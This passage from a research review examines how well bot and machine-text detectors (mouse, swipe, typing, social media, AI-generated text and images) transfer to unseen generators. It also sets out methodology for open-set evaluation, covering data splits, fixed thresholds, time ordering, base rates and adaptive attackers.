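| 16 and 8 | 56.2% | 56.8% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy on the unseen movements improves with network size, but the smaller of the two middle networks was more accurate than the larger. A developer also couldn't have picked the best network from its score on familiar bots, because the network that scored 99.9% on GAN movements reached only 74.0% on the unseen ones.

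The precision and recall reported with the 89.9% accuracy imply that the largest network flagged about 10% of humans in the test with function-based movements, but at most about 5% in the test with GAN movements. A detector with a fixed threshold would flag the same humans in both tests, so either the threshold or the human samples must have changed. The researchers also call 89.9% close to the result of an LSTM trained on function-based movements, but that LSTM had 98.2% accuracy, which means it made less than a fifth as many errors.

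The discriminators that used touch data scored between 65.2% and 87.4% on unseen handcrafted swipes, while the SVM, nearest-neighbour classifier and random forest trained on GAN swipes scored between 51.7% and 53.8%. This advantage disappeared with accelerometer data, where the discriminators scored between 65.3% and 88.8% and the other classifiers between 82.4% and 86.0%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because the discriminators received the whole sequence of points and the other classifiers received only a few summary numbers.

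A discriminator may transfer well because the bots it trains on keep changing as the two networks take turns training, which they did for 50 passes through the data in the mouse study. Once the discriminator learns to detect one flaw, training pushes the other network to remove it, and that network may introduce a different one. The discriminator therefore trains on something like a series of generators, from crude to more realistic. In the two-feature example, a detector trained on bots at (3, 0), then (0, 3), then (−3, 0) has to learn more about where humans lie than one trained only on the first group.

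One reason to doubt this is that a network that keeps updating on the latest bots can forget the earlier ones. Researchers could test this by training one ordinary network on samples saved from every stage of the GAN's training and another on samples from the finished GAN alone. Neither study did so, and the benefit could have come from the raw sequences or the network design instead.

### Training on several generators

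The most obvious remedy is to train on bots from several generators. In the swipe study, a random forest trained on both generators reached 96.5% accuracy with touch data and 99.8% with accelerometer data. Acien and colleagues say that including both kinds of bot clearly improves detection, which is true for those two kinds, but they had no third generator to test whether the forest had become better at catching new ones. The same limit applies to the pooled mouse detector's 98.7% and to the perfect score that Choudhary and colleagues obtained after adding an AI agent's sessions to their training data.

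Leaving a generator out of training gives a better test, and detectors can do badly on it even when their training data is varied. The Twitter detectors of Echeverría and colleagues were trained on more than ten other kinds of bot and still caught only 57.5% of the held-out kind on average. That average doesn't show whether training on fewer kinds would have been worse. To measure the benefit of variety, researchers have to change the number of generators while keeping the amount of data fixed.

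Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, studied detectors of AI-generated text using 20 language models in seven families. They held out either the OPT or the FLAN-T5 family and trained five detectors on two, three, four or five of the other families, always with 12,000 texts in total.

| Detector | OPT, 2 families | OPT, 5 families | FLAN-T5, 2 families | FLAN-T5, 5 families |
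|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.8% | 78.1% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| SCRN | 69.2% | 76.1% | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| PECOLA | 70.1% | 81.1% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| IT:CLUST | 69.4% | 68.4% | 53.1% | 53.6% |
| Pu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 83.2% | 54.7% | 64.5% |

Four of the five detectors gained between 4 and 11 points. BERT has no special protection against new generators, so its gain suggests that variety itself helps. Pu and colleagues conclude that the variety of generators matters more than the volume of data, but they kept the volume constant in their experiment, so they could not compare the two.

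The gain may also depend on which families they added. A family that resembles OPT should help with OPT more than one that doesn't. In the two-feature example, a detector trained on A and B together would also catch C's bots, which have both flaws. It would still miss bots at (−3, 0), because neither training generator errs in that direction.

Covering more generators can also cost accuracy, as with the swipe SVM, which lost about ten points on the pooled bots.

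### Adding another kind of signal

Adding a second signal can help a detector catch bots from an unseen generator if those bots are abnormal in that signal in the same way as the training bots. Adding accelerometer data to the swipe detectors raised accuracy on unseen handcrafted swipes by 31 to 34 points. On unseen GAN swipes, accuracy rose by 12 points for the SVM and 4 for the random forest, but fell by 3.5 for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

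The one-class SVM gained 25 points on GAN swipes when it received the accelerometer signal, so the GAN's motion data was not convincing either. The two-class detectors probably gained less because of their training data. A boundary that excludes the handcrafted generator's random motion readings may leave the GAN's somewhat more realistic readings on the human side.

Choudhary and colleagues found a second signal that was much more reliable. They trained detectors on unmodified agent sessions, then tested them on sessions with altered cursor paths. Some paths were curves made by simple rules, some came from a GAN trained on about 14,000 human movements, and some were replayed recordings of real people. The detectors caught all 1,274 modified sessions. Even with the new paths, the agents still clicked without the usual stream of mouse movement beforehand, and their scrolling still produced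 no mouse-wheel events.

The test was open-set in only one respect, since the agent, browser and automation tool were familiar. The researchers excluded attackers who send mouse and keyboard input through the operating system, although such input could supply the missing events. A second signal that every bot in a study shares may come from one tool they all use, and it will last only as long as bots keep using that tool.

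*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (Khan and Andrews, 2026) uses three signals: writing style, how predictable the words are to a language model, and structural features such as the number of sentences. A separate classifier handles each signal, and a simple model combines their outputs. An attacker who paraphrases a text may make its words less predictable but leave much of its structure and style intact.

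In one test, Khan and Andrews held out the language model GPT-4o and, in turn, each of 11 ways of disguising text. They measured the AUC only at false alarm rates up to 1%. The scores were 0.773 for predictability alone, 0.685 for style alone, 0.663 for structure alone and 0.884 for all three together. If they rescaled this partial AUC in the usual way, so that 0.5 is chance, the average catch rate over that range rose from about 55% with predictability alone to about 77% with all three.

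The method's lead over other detectors was less consistent. On news texts it scored 0.930, barely above a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same examples (0.925). On texts that a person began and a machine continued, it scored 0.612, while an older detector that needs no training scored 0.684. Khan and Andrews say that performance still drops significantly at low false alarm rates.

Using more signals also means collecting more data about people. In the swipe study, 76% of the 600 participants said that apps using biometric information invade privacy, although 82% said they would share such data anonymously if it improved their security.

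### Training a detector to ignore the source

If a detector learns quirks of its training sources, another option is to penalise it for doing so. The social media detector of Qiao and colleagues uses a small language model that receives a written version of an account's profile and a summary of its posts. The model turns these into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

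total loss = classification loss + 0.2 × domain loss + 0.2 × contrastive loss

The classification loss is high when the detector gives the wrong answer about whether an account is a human or a bot.

The domain loss comes from a second classifier, which predicts which of the 13 training datasets an account came from. This classifier learns normally, but its training signal changes sign before it reaches the representation, so updates to the representation make the dataset harder to recognise. If this works, the representation keeps little information about the source.

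The contrastive loss compares pairs of accounts. It is low when two bots or two humans from different datasets have similar representations, and when the representations of bots and humans are far apart. Removing information about the source could also remove information that separates bots from humans, and the contrastive loss counteracts this.

The table shows the macro-F1 of several versions on the two later datasets.

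| Version | TwiBot-20 | Fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| New method without domain or contrastive loss | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| New method without domain loss | 75.7% | 91.5% |
| New method without contrastive loss | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 94.1% |

The full method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 24 points on Fox8-23. When the researchers removed both of its extra losses, its score fell by 4.8 points there and by 2.3 on TwiBot-20. The remaining 19 points on Fox8-23 must come from some other difference between the two setups, such as how the model produces its answer, or from chance, since the ordinary model's scores on that dataset were unstable.

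The method also trains the detector to ignore which dataset an account came from, but a dataset is not the same as a botnet. Some of the 13 datasets contain only humans, such as celebrities, or only bots, such as purchased followers. For these, the dataset determines the correct label, so the domain loss works directly against the classification loss.

Pu and colleagues apply a related idea to text, but they keep the information about the generator and store it separately. Their model starts from BERT's representation of a text and splits it into two branches. One branch learns to recognise AI text in general, and the other learns to identify the family of models that wrote it. The training has three steps:

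- A compression penalty limits how much information each branch can carry, which discourages it from keeping details it doesn't need. The penalty measures how far the branch's output departs from a simple reference distribution.
- The model disturbs each branch by mixing in statistics from the other, and still has to give the right answers.
- Two frozen classifiers check the result. Each branch has to do well on its own task while giving the other task's classifier as little useful information as possible, using the same change of sign as in the social media method.

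The researchers trained on six families and tested on the seventh, for each family in turn.

| Held-out family | BERT | Pu and colleagues' method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% | 8.0 |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% | 4.1 |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% | 4.9 |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% | 7.0 |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% | 1.7 |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% | 0.3 |
| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% | 0.5 |

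The method beats BERT by 3.8 points on average, and the gains are largest on the harder families. The abstract's figure of "up to 24.2%" is for the GLM family and compares the method with Fast-DetectGPT, which doesn't train on labelled texts. The gain over BERT on GLM was 1.7 points.

When Pu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, the compression penalty helped most, adding 3.2 points on FLAN-T5 and 3.4 on OPT. The final step, which most directly removes information about the generator, added 2.1 points on FLAN-T5 and 0.8 on OPT. Limiting how much information a detector retains may therefore help more than specifically removing information about the generator.

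These methods also need varied training data. With two training families, Pu and colleagues' method beat BERT on OPT by only 0.3 points, but with five it beat BERT by 5.1 points. A model can hardly learn which traits differ between generators if it has only two to compare. This is a problem for swipe datasets like the one from 2020, which had only two generators.

### Declining to decide

A detector can also leave samples unclassified if they are unlike anything in its training data. A website could then check these visitors further instead of letting them through or blocking them.

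Khan and Andrews' detector does this with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that outputs both an estimate, μ, and a variance, σ², which grows as a sample gets further from the training data. The detector converts them into a probability that a machine wrote the text:

probability = Φ(μ ÷ √(1 + σ²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If μ is 2, the probability is 98% with a variance of 0, 84% with a variance of 3, and 69% with a variance of 15. A strange text has a high variance, so its probability is near 50%, and the detector can leave it unclassified.

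On texts disguised by a paraphrasing method absent from training, this detector performed best when it classified only the texts on which its confidence was highest, and its performance fell steadily as it classified more. Several older detectors did better as they classified more, so their confidence was misleading. When Khan and Andrews trained the style classifier on English news and tested it on Arabic news, its variance rose sharply, as it should on unfamiliar data.

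Arabic is an easy case because it looks so different from English. A good imitation of a person lies close to the human training samples, so its variance is low and the detector confidently labels it human instead of abstaining. One-class detection misses good imitations for the same reason. The detector's probabilities were also less accurate than Fast-DetectGPT's on news texts, differing from the true frequencies by 23.5 points on average, compared with 10.5.

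Other detectors use simpler rules. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) fits curves to the features of human and machine texts and can reject a value that is implausible under those curves, with a suggested limit of 1% false rejections. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) describes a detector that lists every source it can't rule out at a 5% error level. It gives an answer if the list has exactly one entry and otherwise abstains. The 5% level holds only if new texts resemble the ones used to set it, and texts from a new generator may not. So it makes sense that the study also counts how often the single answer is wrong.

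*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) tested abstention in another kind of text classification. Refusing to classify the most uncertain 1–15% of cases consistently improved results on familiar kinds of text, but the improvements were smaller and less stable on unfamiliar kinds. Abstaining may therefore help bot detectors least with unseen generators, where it is meant to help.

### Updating with a few samples

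Once a new generator appears, a defender may be able to collect some of its output, and very little can be enough. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, 16 accounts from a missed botnet raised the catch rate from under 1% to 87%.

*Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) describes a simple way to update a text detector for a new language model without retraining it. The detector represents each text as a point based on its style and stores the average points for human and AI texts. The researchers generate about 25 texts with the new model and use them to move only the AI average. This substantially improved detection of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

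However, a detector with a single bot average can't center it on two generators at once. In the two-feature example, moving the average from A to B would make the detector stop catching A's bots. Placing it halfway between them would give 85.6% accuracy on both, compared with 93.3% for a detector dedicated to either one.

A detector can learn new generators without severe forgetting. *Fleet* (2026) updated an image detector for five new generators in sequence, using a few samples each time. Accuracy on the original data fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%. Accuracy on GPT-4o's images rose from 88.06% just after the update for that model to 91.04% after the later updates, so learning about other generators seems to have helped.

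Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Images as Tables*, avoid retraining by updating the detector through examples. They give a pretrained model a small table of labelled examples, which it uses to classify each new image, and they change the examples to update the detector. The method beat LATTE, a leading image detector, by up to 8.2% when labels were scarce, but lost by 7.4% in the largest test, which had many labels from every generator. It also did better in tests that moved from one generator to another, which is separate evidence of transfer to unseen generators.

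Detectors may not always need labels to adapt to new images. *DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines one classifier based on an image's content with another based on fine traces in its pixels. When the two disagree on new images, the method uses this to adjust the detector. It averaged 92.0% accuracy on GenImage, a standard benchmark, and outperformed other detectors and other methods of this kind. But if a new generator fools both classifiers in the same way, they will agree, and the method will have little disagreement to use.

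Samples from a public image or language model are easy to collect because anyone can generate more. Collecting them from a private botnet is much harder because a defender has to find its accounts before labelling them. Once a detector has been updated with labelled samples from a generator, high accuracy on that generator is a closed-set result and doesn't show how well the detector will do on the next one.

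### Which gains hold on unseen generators?

The table includes only comparisons on bots, texts or accounts from sources absent from training.

| Method | Data | Change on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only, instead of one other generator | Swipes with accelerometer | +3 to +25 points of accuracy |
| GAN discriminator instead of an ordinary classifier | Swipes, touch only | +11 to +36 points of accuracy, but with different inputs |
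| Five training families instead of two | Text | −1 to +11 points of accuracy |
| Accelerometer added to touch | Swipes | −4 to +34 points of accuracy |
| Three signals instead of the best one | Text | Partial AUC from 0.773 to 0.884 |
| Domain and contrastive losses | Social media accounts | +2.3 and +4.8 points of macro-F1 |
| Separate branches for detection and generator | Text | +0.3 to +8.0 points of accuracy |

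The largest gains are on swipes, where the ordinary detectors started near chance and there were only two generators. The gains on text are smaller, but they come from more generators and fairer comparisons. None of the touch, mouse, typing or web studies compared training on few generators with training on many and then tested on a generator left out of training. The keystroke data of Lotto and colleagues, which covers twelve synthesizers, could already be used for that experiment.

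## How should an open-set test be designed and read?

An open-set test should change only the generator, and researchers should fix the detector's threshold before running it on the new bots. The result estimates the detector's performance on one new source of bots. It is not a worst case, because nobody built the held-out generator to get past this detector.

The errors such a test must avoid are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten known pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73%, training relied at least partly on information that would not be available in practice. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends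 reading the list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

### Separate the people in training and test data

Each person's recordings should go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. Otherwise the detector can learn the habits of the people in the test, and its false alarm rate will look lower than it would be for strangers. Neither Acien and colleagues' swipe study nor Lotto and colleagues' typing study rules out this problem.

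In *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) measured a similar error in touch authentication, where a classifier must recognise a phone's owner by their swipes and reject everyone else. Of the 30 earlier studies they reviewed, 80% had trained the classifier on swipes from the same people who later played the attackers. In an experiment with new data, including the attackers in training changed the equal error rate by 2.55 points, and drawing the training swipes at random from all of a person's sessions, including later ones, changed it by 3.8 points. The effect on a bot detector may be smaller, because telling people from bots depends less on individual habits than recognising one person does.

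If a generator imitates a particular person, for example by copying one typist's rhythm, its samples belong on the same side of the split as that person's.

### Hold out whole families of generators

Changing a setting doesn't make a generator new. A researcher who held out one of Lotto and colleagues' three simple random synthesizers, for example, would have reported an excellent open-set score from a practically closed-set test. Malware research has the same problem. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *TESSERACT* that even one variant of a malware family in the training data may allow a classifier to identify many others.

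Researchers should define the families by how the generators work, before they see any scores. For instance, an AI browsing agent with a new model but a familiar automation tool is only partly new. With social media data, they also have to check that the held-out accounts don't appear in another dataset under a different name, as some purchased followers did in the leave-one-botnet-out test.

### Keep the task, device and recording method the same

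If people and bots did different tasks on different devices, a detector may learn to tell the tasks or devices apart instead of telling people from bots. This was the worry about the CAPTCHA data in the Munich experiment.

Arp and colleagues show how much this can matter, using two published detectors of malicious Android apps. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. One detector's catch rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, and the other's from 88.3% to 73.4%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that one detector found most informative of a harmless app, so it had partly learned to recognise the store. Each detector's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points because harmless apps made up most of the data.

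Phones differ too, for example in how often the screen records a finger's position. In the touch authentication experiment, mixing phone models changed the equal error rate by 3.2 to 5.8 points.

The best remedy is to record people and bots on the same pages, doing the same tasks, with the same script. For existing datasets, Hays and colleagues recommend training simple, inspectable models alongside the complex ones. If one yes-or-no question separates people from bots almost perfectly, researchers should check whether it reflects a real sign of automation, such as missing mouse events, or a quirk of how the data was collected.

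### Fix the threshold before using the new generator

The threshold is part of the detector, so researchers should choose it using only humans and bots from the training side of the split. Arp and colleagues list calibration on test data as a separate pitfall because a security system may perform very differently when its threshold must be set in advance. One swipe detector's accuracy fell close to chance while its reported AUC stayed high, and a threshold chosen with the test labels could have hidden most of that failure.

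Other choices can leak information in the same way. If a team tries ten versions of a detector on the held-out generator and reports the best one, it has used that generator for development. ASVspoof 5 prevents this by providing separate attacks for development.

Setting a low false alarm rate also takes many human samples. With 500 samples, a rate of 1% means five false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. With 10,000 samples, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. These ranges assume independent samples and would be wider if many of the sessions came from the same few people.

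### Publish the full transfer matrix

A single open-set score can hide a failure that appears when the training and test generators are swapped, as it would have for DeAlcala and colleagues' SVM. An average can also hide large differences, such as those between botnets in the leave-one-botnet-out test.

The matrix should label which axis is the training generator, a detail the swipe paper left unclear. It should also give the false alarm rate in every cell. If this rate varies within a row, either something other than the bots changed or the table contains an error.

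### Report the catch rate at a stated false alarm rate

Each cell should give the catch rate at the fixed threshold and the AUC. When the catch rate is low, a high AUC suggests that lowering the threshold could catch many of the missed bots, while a low AUC suggests that doing so would mostly add false alarms.

The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that would block far too many people. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend calculating it only up to a false alarm rate that is acceptable for the application.

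### Keep the data in order of time

A detector in use can learn only from the past, so its training data should be older than its test data. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the years, two published malware classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Pendlebury and colleagues say that earlier guidelines for security evaluations, including Sommer and Paxson's, did not identify this bias.

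The two classes should also come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can separate them by date, as may have happened with Fox8-23.

In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci (2020) proposes testing detectors on both kinds of novelty, new types of bot and changes in existing bots over time. Most published detectors have a score for only one type of bot at one date. The leave-one-botnet-out test measures performance on new types. To test performance on bots that change over time, researchers can use later data or simulated variations of current bots.

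Cresci describes an early Twitter detector that worked on a second wave of bots, which had more social connections than the first and no longer repeated the same messages. The detector failed on a third wave, which spread from 2016.

A time-ordered test can't replace the transfer matrix, because a drop in performance could come from new generators, changes in old ones or changes in human behaviour. It also makes little sense for a simulator that nobody has used in an attack. It suits AI agents better, since researchers can train on one version of a product and test on the next. Regular retraining may not prevent drops in performance, since the extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

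### What an operator sees in a million sessions

Suppose a website receives a million sessions, 5% of them from bots. Its detector flags 1% of human sessions, 99% of bot sessions from generator A and 20% of bot sessions from generator B.

| | All bots from A | Half from A, half from B | All bots from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots caught | 49,500 | 29,750 | 10,000 |
| Bots missed | 500 | 20,250 | 40,000 |
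| Humans flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Total flags | 59,000 | 39,250 | 19,500 |
| Flags that are right | 83.9% | 75.8% | 51.3% |

The last row is the precision. If b is the share of sessions that come from bots, C the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = bC ÷ (bC + (1 − b)F)

When half the bots come from B, the detector misses about 40 times as many bots as when they all come from A, but its precision falls by only eight percentage points. An operator who reviews only flagged sessions would still find that three in four are bots, and would see none of the 20,250 bots the detector missed.

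The number of flags falls by a third, but it would fall by the same amount if all the bots came from A and their share of sessions dropped from 5% to about 3%. In that case, 75.3% of the flags would be right. From the flags alone, the operator could hardly tell whether a new botnet had appeared or bot traffic had declined.

Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would reveal the difference. A thousand of them would contain about 21 bots if half the bots came from B, but on average fewer than one if all came from A. However, the operator would need an independent way to recognise those bots, which may be difficult.

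*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows the same pattern in a network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of alarms are right if the detector catches every intrusion, and about 58% are right if it catches only 70%. Precision depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the share of intrusions caught. In the website example, halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 86.2% when half the bots come from B. The detector would then miss two bots in five but have higher precision than the original detector had when it missed one in a hundred.

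Precision also depends on how common bots are. Against A's bots, the website's detector would have a precision of 99% if half the test set were bots, 83.9% if 5% were, and 50% if 1% were. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require test data to have a realistic share of malware. One of their classifiers had an F1 score of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were, although it caught about the same share of malware in both cases.

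A realistic share of bots is hard to establish. Hays and colleagues report Twitter's claim that fewer than 5% of its monetizable users were bots, but Elon Musk said the figure was much higher. Cresci cites estimates of 15% for active Twitter accounts in 2017 and 71% for accounts that mentioned trending US stocks. A study can avoid choosing one figure by reporting the catch rate and false alarm rate, which each website can use to calculate the precision for its own traffic.

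### An unseen generator is not an adaptive attacker

A held-out generator is new to the detector, but its makers did not design it to evade that detector. An adaptive attacker can study the detector, change the bots and try again, so may do better than any generator in the test. Arp and colleagues say that researchers should usually assume such an attacker, preferably one who knows how the detector works. More than half of the papers they reviewed had an at least partly inappropriate threat model. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points to a decade of separate work on how to evaluate systems against adaptive attackers. A test against an adaptive attacker has to target a specific detector, so a fixed collection of held-out generators can't replace it.

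Attackers can also lower a detector's catch rate by switching between existing generators. If the detector blocks A's bots but misses B's, operators have a reason to switch to B. In the website example, the average catch rate would then fall from 59.5% towards 20%, even though the detector and both generators stayed the same. An average over held-out generators depends on how often attackers use each one, and the detector can change those proportions. The lowest catch rate in the matrix is more cautious, but an adaptive attacker could still push the actual rate below it.

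Many real bots are much cruder than the ones researchers build. Li, Amin Azad and colleagues ran 100 honeysites for seven months in 2020 for *Good Bot, Bad Bot*. Of 30,233 clients that claimed to be Chrome or Firefox, 86.2% were something else, mostly simple programming libraries and command-line tools. A detector's open-set score against realistic synthetic bots could therefore underestimate how much ordinary bot traffic it would catch on a website.

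This evidence has limits for behavioural detectors. A command-line tool doesn't move a mouse or swipe a screen, so a detector may have no movement to analyse, and the website would have to identify the tool another way. The data also can't show how realistic the movements are when a real bot does produce them. The honeysites were new and unadvertised, while well-known websites attract targeted attacks, and the data predates the AI browsing agents in the recent studies.

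### How many generators are enough?

Testing with two generators gives only two directions of transfer, which is too few to support a claim about "unseen bots". The sample size for that claim is the number of independent generator families, so recording more samples from each generator makes the two scores more precise but adds no information about a third generator.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty shrinks. Suppose a detector would fail on a share p of all generator families. The chance that it succeeds on k families chosen at random is (1 − p) to the power k. If it does succeed on all k, the largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is

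p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

With two families, p could be as high as 78%. With twelve, the number of synthesizers in the largest typing study, p could still be as high as 22%, and ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 families. These figures are optimistic because they are valid only if the tests are independent and the families are a random sample of those attackers use. Researchers choose generators they can build or download, and several may share a method, as in that typing study.

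A claim about a detector should therefore name the generators it covers. For instance, DeAlcala and colleagues' LSTM result supports a claim about two pooled typing synthesizers, but not about synthetic typing in general.
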